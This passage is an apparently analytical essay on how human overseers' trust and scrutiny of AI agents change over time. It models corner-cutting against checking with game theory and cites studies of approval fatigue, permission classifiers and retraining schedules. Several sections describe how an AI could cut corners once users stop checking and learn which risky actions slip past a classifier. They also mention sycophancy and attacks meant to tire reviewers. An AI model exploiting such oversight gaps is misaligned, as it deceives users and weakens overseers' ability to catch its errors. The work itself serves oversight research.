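Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that some people came back to sycophantic versions for many hours a day, with devastating consequences. A longer trial that measured return visits would have counted their dependence as a success. Even the version OpenAI restored was sycophantic.

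OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares more about whether people get done what they came for than about how much time they spend. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. People decide over weeks whether to keep using a product, so choosing releases by monthly return rates would take into account much of how users adapt. But return rates would measure users' loyalty rather than how carefully they check the assistant's work, and someone who has stopped checking may well return more often than someone who still checks every line.

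### Stackelberg games without an adapting human

Several methods for training on human feedback are also described as "Stackelberg" games, but the people giving the feedback do not adapt. In one kind, the leader designs the reward, taking into account the behaviour that training will produce, and the follower is the policy trained on that reward. The human preference data behind the reward stay the same throughout.

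*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) proposes a method in which both players are language-model policies. The leader writes a reply, and the follower reads it and tries to write one that people would prefer. A fixed function gives the probability that a person would prefer one reply to the other.

The leader-follower setup is useful when people's preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of annotators rank three replies in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so no reply beats both of the others. If the leader offers A, the follower can answer with C.

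Pásztor and colleagues use a two-timescale gradient method to train the two policies at different speeds, but both timescales apply to the AI. The annotators never become more trusting or more careful, so the method's equilibrium can't be used to predict how closely a real overseer would eventually scrutinize the AI.

### A faster clock within conversations

An AI's weights change only when it is retrained, but its behaviour can change much sooner. A language model's replies depend on what the user has written so far and, in products with memory, on earlier conversations. An assistant could therefore cut more corners for a user who approves everything than for one who reads every line, and it could switch within minutes. Training determines how the assistant adjusts to different users, so that pattern changes only with new releases.

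OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it has also acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could degrade in long conversations.

How much training accounts for the user's adaptation again depends on the length of the interaction it scores. Suppose developers reward an assistant for its results over a one-hour conversation. A user whose habits change with a time constant of τ = two weeks completes only 0.3% of the adjustment in that hour, so training would ignore almost all of it. A user who becomes less vigilant with τ = ten minutes completes more than 99%. Training could then reward the assistant for working carefully at the start and cutting corners once the user has stopped checking its work.

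## How quickly overseers change their trust and scrutiny

In the examples so far, each overseer has had a single adaptation time, τ, of between ten minutes and two weeks. Measurements suggest that one person can have several. Attention to a stream of approval prompts can fade within an hour, while decisions about what to delegate may keep shifting for months. Whether the human adapts more slowly than the AI therefore depends on the habit.

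### Attention within a session

Anthropic measured the quickest of these changes in a test of its coding agent, Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a practice environment, where the agent asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 13.6% of them rejected the command.

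The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If it falls exponentially towards zero, the time constant is about 40 prompts, or 40 minutes at one prompt a minute. The time constant is shorter if the rate levels off above zero.

There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Anthropic published them in August 2026 to support a product change that made automated approval the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so a bad approval would not have hurt them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who had already got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

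The decline itself has independent support. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people's attention to security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. In a separate three-week experiment with permission warnings on phones, people heeded fewer warnings over time. Changing the look of the warnings slowed the decline in both experiments.

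Some of this may be a sensible response to evidence, since 50 harmless prompts are a reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. But that evidence is still there the next day, so the overnight recovery suggests that repetition also wears attention down. In the running example, this would be like an increase in the cost term for checking. If that term doubled during a session, from ½h² to h², the overseer's best response would halve, from h = a to h = a/2, even if the AI's behaviour had not changed.

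Users who approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts still reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so approval fatigue doesn't extend to everything the agent asks. A plan gives people more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't reflect attention alone. The gap is consistent with Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions and found that people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

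Developers who review code carefully don't always review an agent's actions carefully either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not significant. A single h for each overseer can't represent this, because the same person can be strict about code and lax about commands.

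### Delegation over weeks and months

People can also stop checking by changing a setting. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had reached 750 sessions with Claude Code used full automatic approval in over 40% of sessions, about twice the rate among new users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes both changes to experienced users no longer approving each action and instead stepping in when something goes wrong.

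Both habits are part of h, and they moved in opposite directions, so it is hard to tell whether total scrutiny rose or fell. Interruptions are also only a loose measure of scrutiny. About a third of them supplied missing context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The comparison also mixes changes within users with differences between them. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged at least about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted to delegate from the start. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the rise may also come from users gradually finding the setting they preferred.

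A better sign of slow adaptation is how long people let the agent work without stopping. The turn length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. Anthropic found that the increase was smooth across model releases. We would expect a jump at each release if users had been reacting promptly to new versions. However, these turns are extreme cases, and the figure fell after mid-January as the number of users doubled.

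Standing permissions spread at a similar pace. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run certain shell commands without asking, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. If the remaining users kept adopting such rules at the same proportional rate, 63% of them would have done so after about 48 weeks.

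That pace describes a whole population, but each individual switches in a moment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents with coding agents and traces 80 of them partly to users who had allowed every action in advance. The alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session, many of which showed a command without making its effects clear. These users went from checking every action to checking none, though we can't tell from incident reports how common this is.

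Reviewers of AI-written code have changed more gradually. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' contributions to open-source projects over seven months. Approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between the first tenth and the last, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The change tracked how many reviews a person had done, not the date. Approval showed no sign of levelling off, gaining 5.4 points between the first and fifth tenths and another 9.1 by the last. τ can't be estimated from a curve that is still rising, but it must be long compared with the time over which most of these reviewers were observed.

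Yu and colleagues favour habituation over justified trust as the explanation, because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But comments could also fall without habituation. An approval usually needs fewer comments than a rejection, however carefully the reviewer reads the code. And a reviewer who correctly expects fewer faults should check less, just as the overseer's best response falls as a rises in the running example. The team had no measure of whether the agents' code was improving, and acknowledges that such improvement could explain the rise in approvals.

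Drivers who supervise partly automated cars have changed their behaviour within a month. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes two studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. In one, 14 people new to such systems drove a Tesla with Autopilot for four weeks. According to Quartz, reminders to pay attention rose by 26% between the first and fourth weeks, while escalations to stronger warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to respond to the reminders faster but had not become more attentive.

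The other study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, used Volvo's Pilot Assist. Two groups of ten drivers were more likely to be distracted or to take both hands off the wheel in the second two weeks than in the first two. A third group, of nine drivers, was highly distracted throughout. Either they had adapted almost at once, or they were already paying so little attention that it had no room to fall.

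### Beliefs about the AI's reliability

Beliefs about how often the AI is right influence all these habits. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people each did three tasks with a simulated AI, with ten rounds per task. The AI was right about 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. In each round, people decided whether to use the AI's answer, found out whether the answer was right, and then stated how likely the AI was to be right in future.

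On average, people moved their estimates in the direction Bayes' rule implies, but only about half as far. They also carried beliefs from one task into the next, although the AI's accuracy in one task did not predict its accuracy in another. Someone who finished a task with ten points more confidence in the AI started the next with three to four points more.

An overseer who adjusts their trust in an AI by half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes after each outcome takes more than twice as long to learn how reliable it is, because the adjustments shrink as evidence accumulates. Suppose an overseer's initial belief carries as much weight as ten observations. If they follow Bayes' rule, they will on average close 63% of the gap between that belief and the AI's true reliability after about 17 outcomes. If they take half the Bayesian step each time, they will need about 65.

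*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that 67.3% of the changes in stated belief were exactly zero, whereas that calculation assumes people update a little after every outcome. If a slope of 1 is a full Bayesian update, the slope was 0.494 across all reports but 0.949 among those that changed. People were also more likely to change their reports when the outcome was further from what they expected. The average looks like slow learning, but the individual reports look more like long periods without change, interrupted by nearly complete updates.

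The three researchers warn against taking this as proof that people update in a near-Bayesian way whenever they update at all. The slope is higher because it is calculated only from the reports that changed. A report could also stay the same because the person's belief changed only slightly, because they tend to round, or because they were tired of answering the same question. The researchers leave the connection between these reports and people's actual reliance on the AI to later work.

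With clear and immediate feedback, beliefs can change in minutes. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right, in an experiment that took about nine minutes. When the AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy, people judged correctly 62% of the time in the first ten of 50 rounds and 86% of the time in the last ten.

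Li and Steyvers then fitted a learning model with separate rates for right and wrong answers. With an overconfident AI, the learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. With an underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after a wrong answer and 0.51 after a right one. So trust fell faster than it rose only with the overconfident AI. For example, suppose someone gives that AI a 50% chance of being right when it reports 50% confidence. A wrong answer at that level would lower the estimate to about 44%, and a right one would raise it to about 54%.

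People also differed in how quickly they adjusted. In one version of the task, the AI was more often right when it reported low confidence, and 44% of participants failed to learn this. After a wrong answer, the participants who learned it revised how they interpreted the AI's confidence about 30 times as fast as those who didn't.

Unequal reactions to good and bad news can move the point where oversight settles. Suppose an overseer checks a random sample of the AI's work. After finding a shortcut, they close a small fraction u of the gap between h and 1, and after finding clean work they close a small fraction d of the gap between h and 0. Scrutiny stays level on average when:

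u·a·(1−h) = d·(1−a)·h

If u and d are equal, this gives h = a, the usual best response. If the AI also plays its best response, a = 1−h, the condition becomes h/(1−h) = √(u/d). An overseer who reacts 1.6 times as strongly to shortcuts as to clean work (0.46 to 0.29) settles at h = 0.56. One who reacts four times as strongly settles at h = 2/3 and a = 1/3, the same outcome as when the overseer leads, even though this overseer ignores how the AI responds.

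The earlier proof that adaptation rates don't move the resting points still holds, but it assumes a single rate for each side. Nobody has shown that the ratios from a nine-minute guessing game apply to scrutiny at work. If the asymmetry went the other way, as it did with the underconfident AI, scrutiny would settle below 1/2.

### When a new version breaks old expectations

A new release can invalidate what overseers have learned about an AI. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. Over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a more accurate version that makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and she has no way of knowing this.

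In one experiment, people played a game in which they could accept an AI's label for an object or work out the answer themselves. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and working it out earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a visible pattern, such as mislabeling blue squares. After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers switched to a version that was right 85% of the time. Teams of a player and the AI did better after the update if the new version made no new kinds of mistake, but if it did, they did worse than with no update at all, because players had to learn the pattern again.

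A player who avoids all the first version's mistakes earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. If the new version makes all its mistakes on objects where the player has learned to trust the AI, the same habits earn 0.2 cents, even though the AI has improved. The player applies as much scrutiny overall as before, but to the wrong objects.

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. When they retrained a simple model for predicting deaths in hospital on more data, it became more accurate overall, but its compatibility was only 40%. They proposed an extra training penalty for new mistakes. A follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), notes that this generally reduces accuracy somewhat.

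Later studies suggest that people are slow to notice such changes. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises research in which users often kept their trust after an update had made the AI worse. It also cites evidence that simply telling people about an update can help restore trust after failures. A release note may therefore affect how soon overseers start to relearn how much to trust the AI.

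### Several clocks and sudden switches

There is little evidence on long-run change. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works on people and AI adapting to each other. Only 11 had observed more than one episode of interaction, and only seven dealt with adaptation on both sides. The times below are therefore rough, and those for prompts, beliefs and permissions depend on the assumptions made above.

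| Habit | What drives the change | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to repeated prompts | Number of prompts seen, with partial recovery overnight | 40 prompts |
| Beliefs about reliability, with immediate feedback | Observed successes and failures | Tens of outcomes |
| Knowing where the AI fails | A new release | Under 75 decisions to relearn |
| Handling a car's attention reminders | Weeks of use | Within four weeks |
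| Approval of AI-written code | Number of reviews | Still rising after months |
| Standing permissions | A single decision by each user | 48 weeks for users as a group |

Moghaddam and Alipour propose a model with a fast loop for interaction and a slow loop in which both the AI and the human learn. The measurements don't fully fit this division, because some human learning is as fast as the interaction. If developers retrain an AI every five hours, its users' attention changes faster than the AI does, but their permission settings change much more slowly.

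Smooth two-timescale models can handle part of this. When overseers' attention rises and falls many times between versions, its average is what affects the AI, as in Borkar's extension to fast variables that never settle. Habits that take a year to change are nearly constant on the AI's timescale. Sudden switches are harder to model because the theorem requires both sides' rules to vary without jumps.

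In the running example, suppose an overseer changes scrutiny, h, only when it is more than 1/3 away from the best response, and the AI always reaches its own best response, a = 1−h. The gap is then |1−2h|, so every h from 1/3 to 2/3 is a resting point. The resting point at h = 2/3 is the outcome in which the overseer leads, with a loss of 0.333. At h = 1/3, the overseer checks a third of the work while the AI cuts two-thirds of the corners it could, and the loss is 0.5. Where scrutiny settles depends on where it starts, so inertia can preserve lax oversight as well as strict oversight.

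Standing permissions are worse because they cut off the evidence that might lead the overseer to reconsider. With h = 0, the AI's best response is a = 1, which raises the overseer's cost to 1. The overseer would then do better to start checking again, but without checks may not find this out until the damage is visible.

Hearing about problems elsewhere may not be enough to make overseers review agents' actions more closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of developers who knew of none. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

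### When software does the approving

Several companies have concluded that they should ask people for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites responses to a US government consultation in which Perplexity and Anthropic identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued for referring only uncertain or high-impact actions to people. The document also cites work at Google DeepMind on potential attacks designed to tire reviewers out. An AI agent can therefore partly control how quickly its overseer's scrutiny declines, since more frequent requests wear down attention sooner.

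Anthropic went further and handed most approvals to a classifier, a program that judges each action the agent proposes. It allows safe actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In the test with 1,053 dangerous commands, it blocked 89%, and its performance did not change with session length. The human testers caught six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the total only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

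Results from real use are similar but less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly ask for. Users chose their own approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The classifier is now the overseer for the actions it covers. It doesn't tire, and its standards change only when Anthropic updates it, which changes scrutiny for all its users at once. In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. Its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

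An AI trained on its latest log is better suited to an overseer like this than to a human one, because the next version will probably face the same scrutiny that the log recorded. But a classifier is also more likely than a distracted person to miss the same kinds of action every time, so training could teach the agent which risky actions get through while the overall catch rate still looks high. The running example leaves out this risk because it treats checks as random, which is a fair description of a distracted person.

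The classifier doesn't judge code quality, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. That user will have seen few prompts, so they should be less worn down by them but may be out of practice. Users who switch off the automated mode get their old permission rules back, including the broad ones that the classifier had been overriding.

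## How the interval between deployments changes the outcome

A coding assistant updated every five hours could leave people with quite different habits from one updated every six weeks, even if both learn from the same people. If the AI and its overseers each learn as if the other's behavior were fixed, the interval between releases doesn't change the Nash equilibrium, but it can determine whether they ever reach it. If the slower side learns from outcomes, the interval also affects which side can lead.

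### Overshooting between releases

The smooth learning equations ignore the jumps between versions. Suppose instead that at each release the AI switches to its best response to the scrutiny people are applying at that moment, then stays fixed for one retraining interval, T. During that time the overseer closes a fraction κ of the gap between present scrutiny and the best response to the new version:

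κ = 1 − e^(−T/τ)

If scrutiny is h at one release, the new version has a = 1 − h. The overseer moves towards h = a, so by the next release scrutiny is h + κ(1 − 2h). Each interval therefore multiplies scrutiny's deviation from the Nash value of 1/2 by 1 − 2κ.

| Retraining interval | κ | Distance from Nash multiplied by | Scrutiny at successive releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.1τ | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.20, 0.26, 0.30, 0.34 |
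| T = τ | 0.63 | −0.26 | 0.20, 0.58, 0.48, 0.51 |
| T = 3τ | 0.95 | −0.90 | 0.20, 0.77, 0.26, 0.72 |
| T far longer than τ | 1 | −1 | 0.20, 0.80, 0.20, 0.80 |

When the interval between deployments is short, people have barely begun to react before the next version arrives, so scrutiny moves slowly towards 1/2. Longer intervals give them time to overshoot that level. For example, if overseers check only 20% of the work (h = 0.2), the next version is reckless (a = 0.8), and they respond by checking 80%. The version trained under that stricter checking has a = 0.2, so people go back to checking 20%. This cycle continues indefinitely if people adapt fully between releases.

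If τ is two weeks, T = 3τ means a release every six weeks, which is Meta's average pace. The distance from the Nash equilibrium would then take about 40 weeks to halve. With a release every 34 hours (T = 0.1τ), the distance would halve in under five days.

The overseer's average cost is lower in the endless cycle than at the Nash equilibrium. If people are fully adjusted for nearly all of each interval, their cost alternates between 0.48 and 0.18, averaging 0.33, compared with 0.375 at Nash. But this assumes that harm is proportional to the number of uncaught shortcuts, and an organisation that one bad month could ruin would not want the cycle.

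The swings can also grow. Suppose checking takes half as much effort, ¼h² instead of ½h². The overseer's best response becomes h = 2a, with a slope of 2, and the Nash equilibrium moves to h = 2/3 and a = 1/3. Each release now multiplies the distance from Nash by 1 − 3κ, so the distance shrinks only if κ is below 2/3, which means T is below about 1.1τ. If people adapt fully between releases and start at h = 0.6, scrutiny goes to 0.8, then 0.4, then 1, and then alternates between 0 and 1. The equilibrium is the same at every interval, and smooth learning would reach it, but rare releases prevent the overseer and the AI from settling there. Easier checking makes this more likely because people react more strongly to each version.

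Developers can damp the swings without releasing more often. The multiplier of −0.90 assumes that the AI responds only to the scrutiny at the end of the interval. If developers train it on the log of the whole interval, the early part still reflects people's old habits, and at T = 3τ the distance from equilibrium shrinks by roughly half per release. Developers can also move each version only part of the way to its best response. If people adjust fully and each version moves halfway, a pair that starts at h = a = 0.2 reaches the Nash equilibrium in one release.

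### Waiting for people to settle

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, analysed retraining a model on data from people who react slowly to its predictions. In one of their examples, each round's data are a mixture of the previous round's data and the data people would produce if they had fully adjusted to the current model. This has the same form as the κ rule. They compared retraining every round with waiting until people had nearly finished adjusting.

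Retraining every round and waiting between retrainings both converge if people's reactions are weak enough, but waiting usually takes longer. In a simulation of loan applicants, three groups reacted to each new credit-scoring model with different delays. Retraining every round took less total time at all three strengths of reaction tested. Waiting needed fewer retrainings at two of them, which could matter if training is expensive.

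Frequent retraining doesn't prevent every kind of instability. In another of their examples, a higher prediction leads people to produce higher outcomes, which raise the next prediction. If people react strongly enough, the predictions grow without limit, even if people have time to settle between retrainings. Corner-cutting is different because more of it leads to more scrutiny, which trains the AI to cut fewer corners. Shorter intervals can prevent overcorrection in a loop like that, but they would not stop an AI and its users from drifting ever further in the same direction, as might happen with flattery.

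*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends stability to sequences of models. A sequence is stable if no fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced. The endless cycle between 0.2 and 0.8 is not stable in this sense. The AI's training loss averages 0.01 over the cycle, whereas a constant a = 1/2 would have averaged −0.125 against the same scrutiny, so the developers also have a reason to break the cycle.

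*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the optimal model, when people react slowly, as the one with the lowest long-term loss. Brown and colleagues proved that the optimal model is close to the stable model when people's reactions are weak. In the running example people react strongly, so the stable model (the Nash outcome) and the optimal model (the AI-led outcome) are far apart.

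### When the slower side learns from results

Zrnic and colleagues proved that if an algorithm's owner and the people it classifies both learn, play converges to the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. In oversight, the developer who trains the AI is like the owner and can choose how often to update, while the overseers are like the people being classified and adapt at their own pace. Frequent retraining makes the overseers the slower side, so it should produce the overseer-led outcome, h = 2/3 and a = 1/3. Rare retraining should produce the AI-led outcome, in which h and a are both 1/3.

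The theorem assumes that each side has a single best response to anything the other does. The faster side only has to learn to do well against an opponent that stays fixed throughout each epoch (the period between two updates by the slower side), which ordinary training on a log can achieve.

The slower side must also learn from outcomes measured after the other side has reacted, which is an assumption and does not follow from being slow. If people are slower, the theorem assumes that their average loss, measured after the algorithm has reacted, approaches the lowest that any fixed behaviour could achieve. If the developer is slower, it follows a search rule that scores each version by its loss after people have reacted.

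Zrnic and colleagues argue that the assumption about people is just ordinary rationality. In their spam example, almost all of a spammer's clicks depend on the retrained filter, so the spammer has little reason to optimise against the old one. They also cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off together to create a shortage, then returned once the pricing algorithm had raised fares. Those drivers clearly understood how the algorithm would react.

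But people can suffer a loss without connecting it to their own earlier behaviour. An overseer who always best-responds to the current AI also suffers most of the loss after the AI has adapted, and still ends up at the Nash equilibrium.

To learn from results, the developer changes the policy by a small step in a random direction at the start of an epoch, deploys it and waits for people to react. The developer then estimates the slope by dividing the resulting cost by the size of the step, with a plus or minus sign for its direction. Suppose the AI is at a = 0.5 and the step is 0.1. Once overseers have adjusted, the training cost is −0.06 at a = 0.6 and −0.16 at a = 0.4, so the two slope estimates are −0.6 and 1.6. Their average, 0.5, equals the total derivative at the Nash equilibrium, but the first estimate alone would move the policy in the wrong direction.

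Noise of this kind makes the search slow. If people settle fully within each epoch, the total excess cost over N epochs, compared with leading optimally from the start, grows no faster than √d × N^(3/4), where d is the number of quantities the developer adjusts. The bound on the average excess per epoch therefore falls as 1/N^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many epochs. A developer who had released a version every six weeks for a year would need another 15 years at the same pace. The search may do better than this bound, but with billions of model weights to adjust, the bound is too large to be useful. The method is better suited to adjusting a few settings, such as the size of a penalty on shortcuts.

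Zrnic and colleagues also argue that people don't have to settle fully in every epoch, because their habits carry over from one epoch to the next while the developer's policy moves by ever smaller steps. If people close half the gap between their current habits and where they would settle in each epoch, the remaining gap is about as large as the latest step, so it shrinks as the steps do. On this argument, people, who are the faster side here, need only a fixed number of updates per epoch. If they instead started from scratch each time, the errors would keep adding up.

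However, the proof doesn't account for the random trial steps, which don't shrink over the search. People who close half of their gap respond to only half of each trial step, so the search underestimates their reaction. In the running example, it settles at a = 1/(2+κ) instead of 1/3, which gives 0.4 when κ is 1/2. With epochs of three human adaptation times, the search settles at 0.339, so a fixed number of updates can still be good enough in practice.

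### When both sides prefer people to lead

Zrnic and colleagues found that both sides can do better if people lead. Suppose a model predicts an outcome from one feature, such as a test score, and people want high predictions. The feature has mean 0, variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and people can inflate it by up to 2 units. If everyone inflates it by μ, the model's best weight is 1/(1+μ²).

When the developer leads, people inflate the feature by the full 2 units whatever positive weight the developer chooses. The best weight is then 1/5, which raises each prediction by 2 × 1/5 = 0.4. When people lead, they foresee that an inflated feature will get less weight, so they inflate it by only 1 unit. The feature keeps a weight of 1/2, and their predictions rise by 0.5. The model's loss, apart from unavoidable noise, falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

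The example depends on the model having no constant term. A model with one could subtract any inflation that everyone shares, and people would gain nothing. A second result, which is harder to dismiss, is for logistic regression when only people with a negative true label can change their features. In that setting, neither side is ever worse off when people lead.

The simulations used logistic regression on 100 data points and ran for 50,000 epochs, with 100 or 200 fast updates in each. When people could change their features a lot and no more than half had positive labels, both sides did better if people led. The advantage disappeared when 90% had positive labels or people could change their features less. The slower side always used the search rule, so the simulations do not test whether it would learn from results unprompted. The theory also allows for very long runs, and an organisation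 that revised its checking policy once a week would take more than 950 years to complete 50,000 epochs.

If both sides can choose their pace and both want to lead, each has a reason to slow down. Zrnic and colleagues note that this could stop them from interacting at all.

### Sellers that reprice at different speeds

Online retailers make a similar choice about how often to change prices. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large American retailers over about 18 months. Two of the retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. When one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fastest made 13% and 34% more price changes to the same product over the next three days. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest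 one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

Their explanation is that repricing speed works as a commitment. The slower seller knows that its rival will undercut any price it sets, so it gains little by cutting its own price. Suppose the faster seller can reprice n times, at equal intervals, while the slower one's price stays in place. Its first price doesn't respond to the slower seller's new one, but the rest do. The slower seller therefore gives a weight of α = (n−1)/n to its profit after the rival has reacted, and 1 − α to its profit before. With α = 0 the result is the Nash equilibrium, and with α = 1 the slower seller is a full leader. In a simple two-seller market the model gives:

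| Faster seller's repricings per period | α | Prices (slower, faster) | Profits (slower, faster) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1.20, 1.10 | 1.08, 1.21 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.50, 1.25 | 1.13, 1.56 |

The weight α has the same role as ρ, the share of the AI's response that an overseer takes into account. Suppose an organisation sets its checking policy once a year, judges it by the whole year's results and gets a new AI version every six weeks. If the first version predates the policy, α is about 0.88, and the organisation would choose h = 0.65, close to the leader's 2/3.

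Both sellers earn more when they reprice at different speeds, so neither wants to match the other. In the model, if both reprice once per period, one would pay up to 21% of its profit to reprice twice, and if both reprice twice, one would pay up to 8% to slow down. MacKay and Brown reported in a submission to Britain's competition authority that one repricing service charged $249 a month to react within 90 seconds and $79 a month for hourly changes.

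The price data are consistent with this account but do not prove it. Brown and MacKay found that shipping and distribution costs were not the main reason for the price gaps, but they acknowledged that demand could differ between retailers. Their model also assumes that the slower seller foresees its rival's reaction. The evidence that fast retailers respond to slow ones is stronger than the evidence that slow ones plan for those responses.

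The faster seller isn't always the follower. In Brown and MacKay (2025), *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, the faster firm can also commit to a pricing rule for several periods. This lets it push prices well above the competitive level, even if its rival cares only about short-run profit, and earn more than it would from full collusion. An AI that retrains quickly could lead in a similar way if its developers kept a fixed rule for how it responds to scrutiny, but ordinary retraining on each new log doesn't commit the developers to such a rule.

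### Delays that discourage manipulation

Users who know that their reactions train the next version have a reason to distort them. For example, someone who wants shorter answers might reject good long ones. Delaying the next version weakens this incentive, just as it weakens a far-sighted AI's incentive to mislead its overseer.

If a user values tomorrow's payoff at 90% of today's, the formula from Haghtalab and colleagues shows that a 47-day delay limits what the user will sacrifice on any day to a tenth of the largest possible payoff. A 70-day delay lowers the limit to a hundredth. A five-hour loop doesn't provide this protection, although most users probably never think this far ahead.

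Training in batches does not guarantee that all feedback is delayed. Feedback from the first day of a six-week log waits six weeks to take effect, but feedback from the last day could take effect almost at once. Haghtalab and colleagues address this by running two copies of the learner on alternate batches, so that feedback from each batch skips the next batch and affects the one after. This at most doubles the learner's total loss compared with leading optimally. A developer could get similar protection by leaving a gap between closing the log and releasing the version trained on it.

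Delays also slow learning. The simplest method rotates through as many copies of the learner as there are rounds of delay, which can multiply the total loss by that number. With better scheduling, the delay often adds to the total loss only once. For a seller who is learning what buyers will pay, the extra loss is roughly proportional to how far ahead the buyers look, regardless of how long the selling goes on.

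In oversight, delay can also bring back the overshooting that frequent releases prevent. Suppose developers retrain continuously but always on old data, and the overseer's best response has a slope of 2. Scrutiny and corner-cutting then swing more and more widely if the data are more than about 1.2τ old. If τ is two weeks, this threshold is 17 days, well below the 47 days needed to discourage the user in the example.

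### Retraining intervals in practice

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers talk to a language model and choose between pairs of replies. About once a week, the team retrained both the reward model and the chat model, then gave the new version to the crowdworkers so that they would compare better replies. Weekly updates were unusual enough in 2022 to be a research contribution. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models to those trained on a static dataset. The study did not examine whether the crowdworkers' own standards changed from week to week.

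Production systems have since been updated much faster. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Cursor, September 2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It handled over 400 million requests a day, and the team needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. They contrast this with most other language model developers, who release a new version every few months. The five-hour cycle for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, followed in 2026.

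Whether releases on such schedules come faster than people adapt depends on the habit. The table shows how much of an adjustment people would complete between releases. It uses the 40-minute figure for attention to a stream of prompts, the assumed two weeks for general checking habits, and the 48 weeks for standing permissions.

| Retraining interval | Attention (τ = 40 minutes) | Checking habits (τ = 2 weeks) | Standing permissions (τ = 48 weeks) |
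|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (Cursor Tab) | 95% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 5 hours (Composer) | over 99% | 1.5% | 0.06% |
| 1 week (Bai and colleagues) | 100% | 39% | 2% |
| 6 weeks (Meta) | 100% | 95% | 12% |

The attention column assumes an unbroken stream of prompts, with no overnight recovery. On these figures, checking habits could overshoot at Meta's pace but not at Cursor's. Standing permissions change too slowly to overshoot on any of these schedules.

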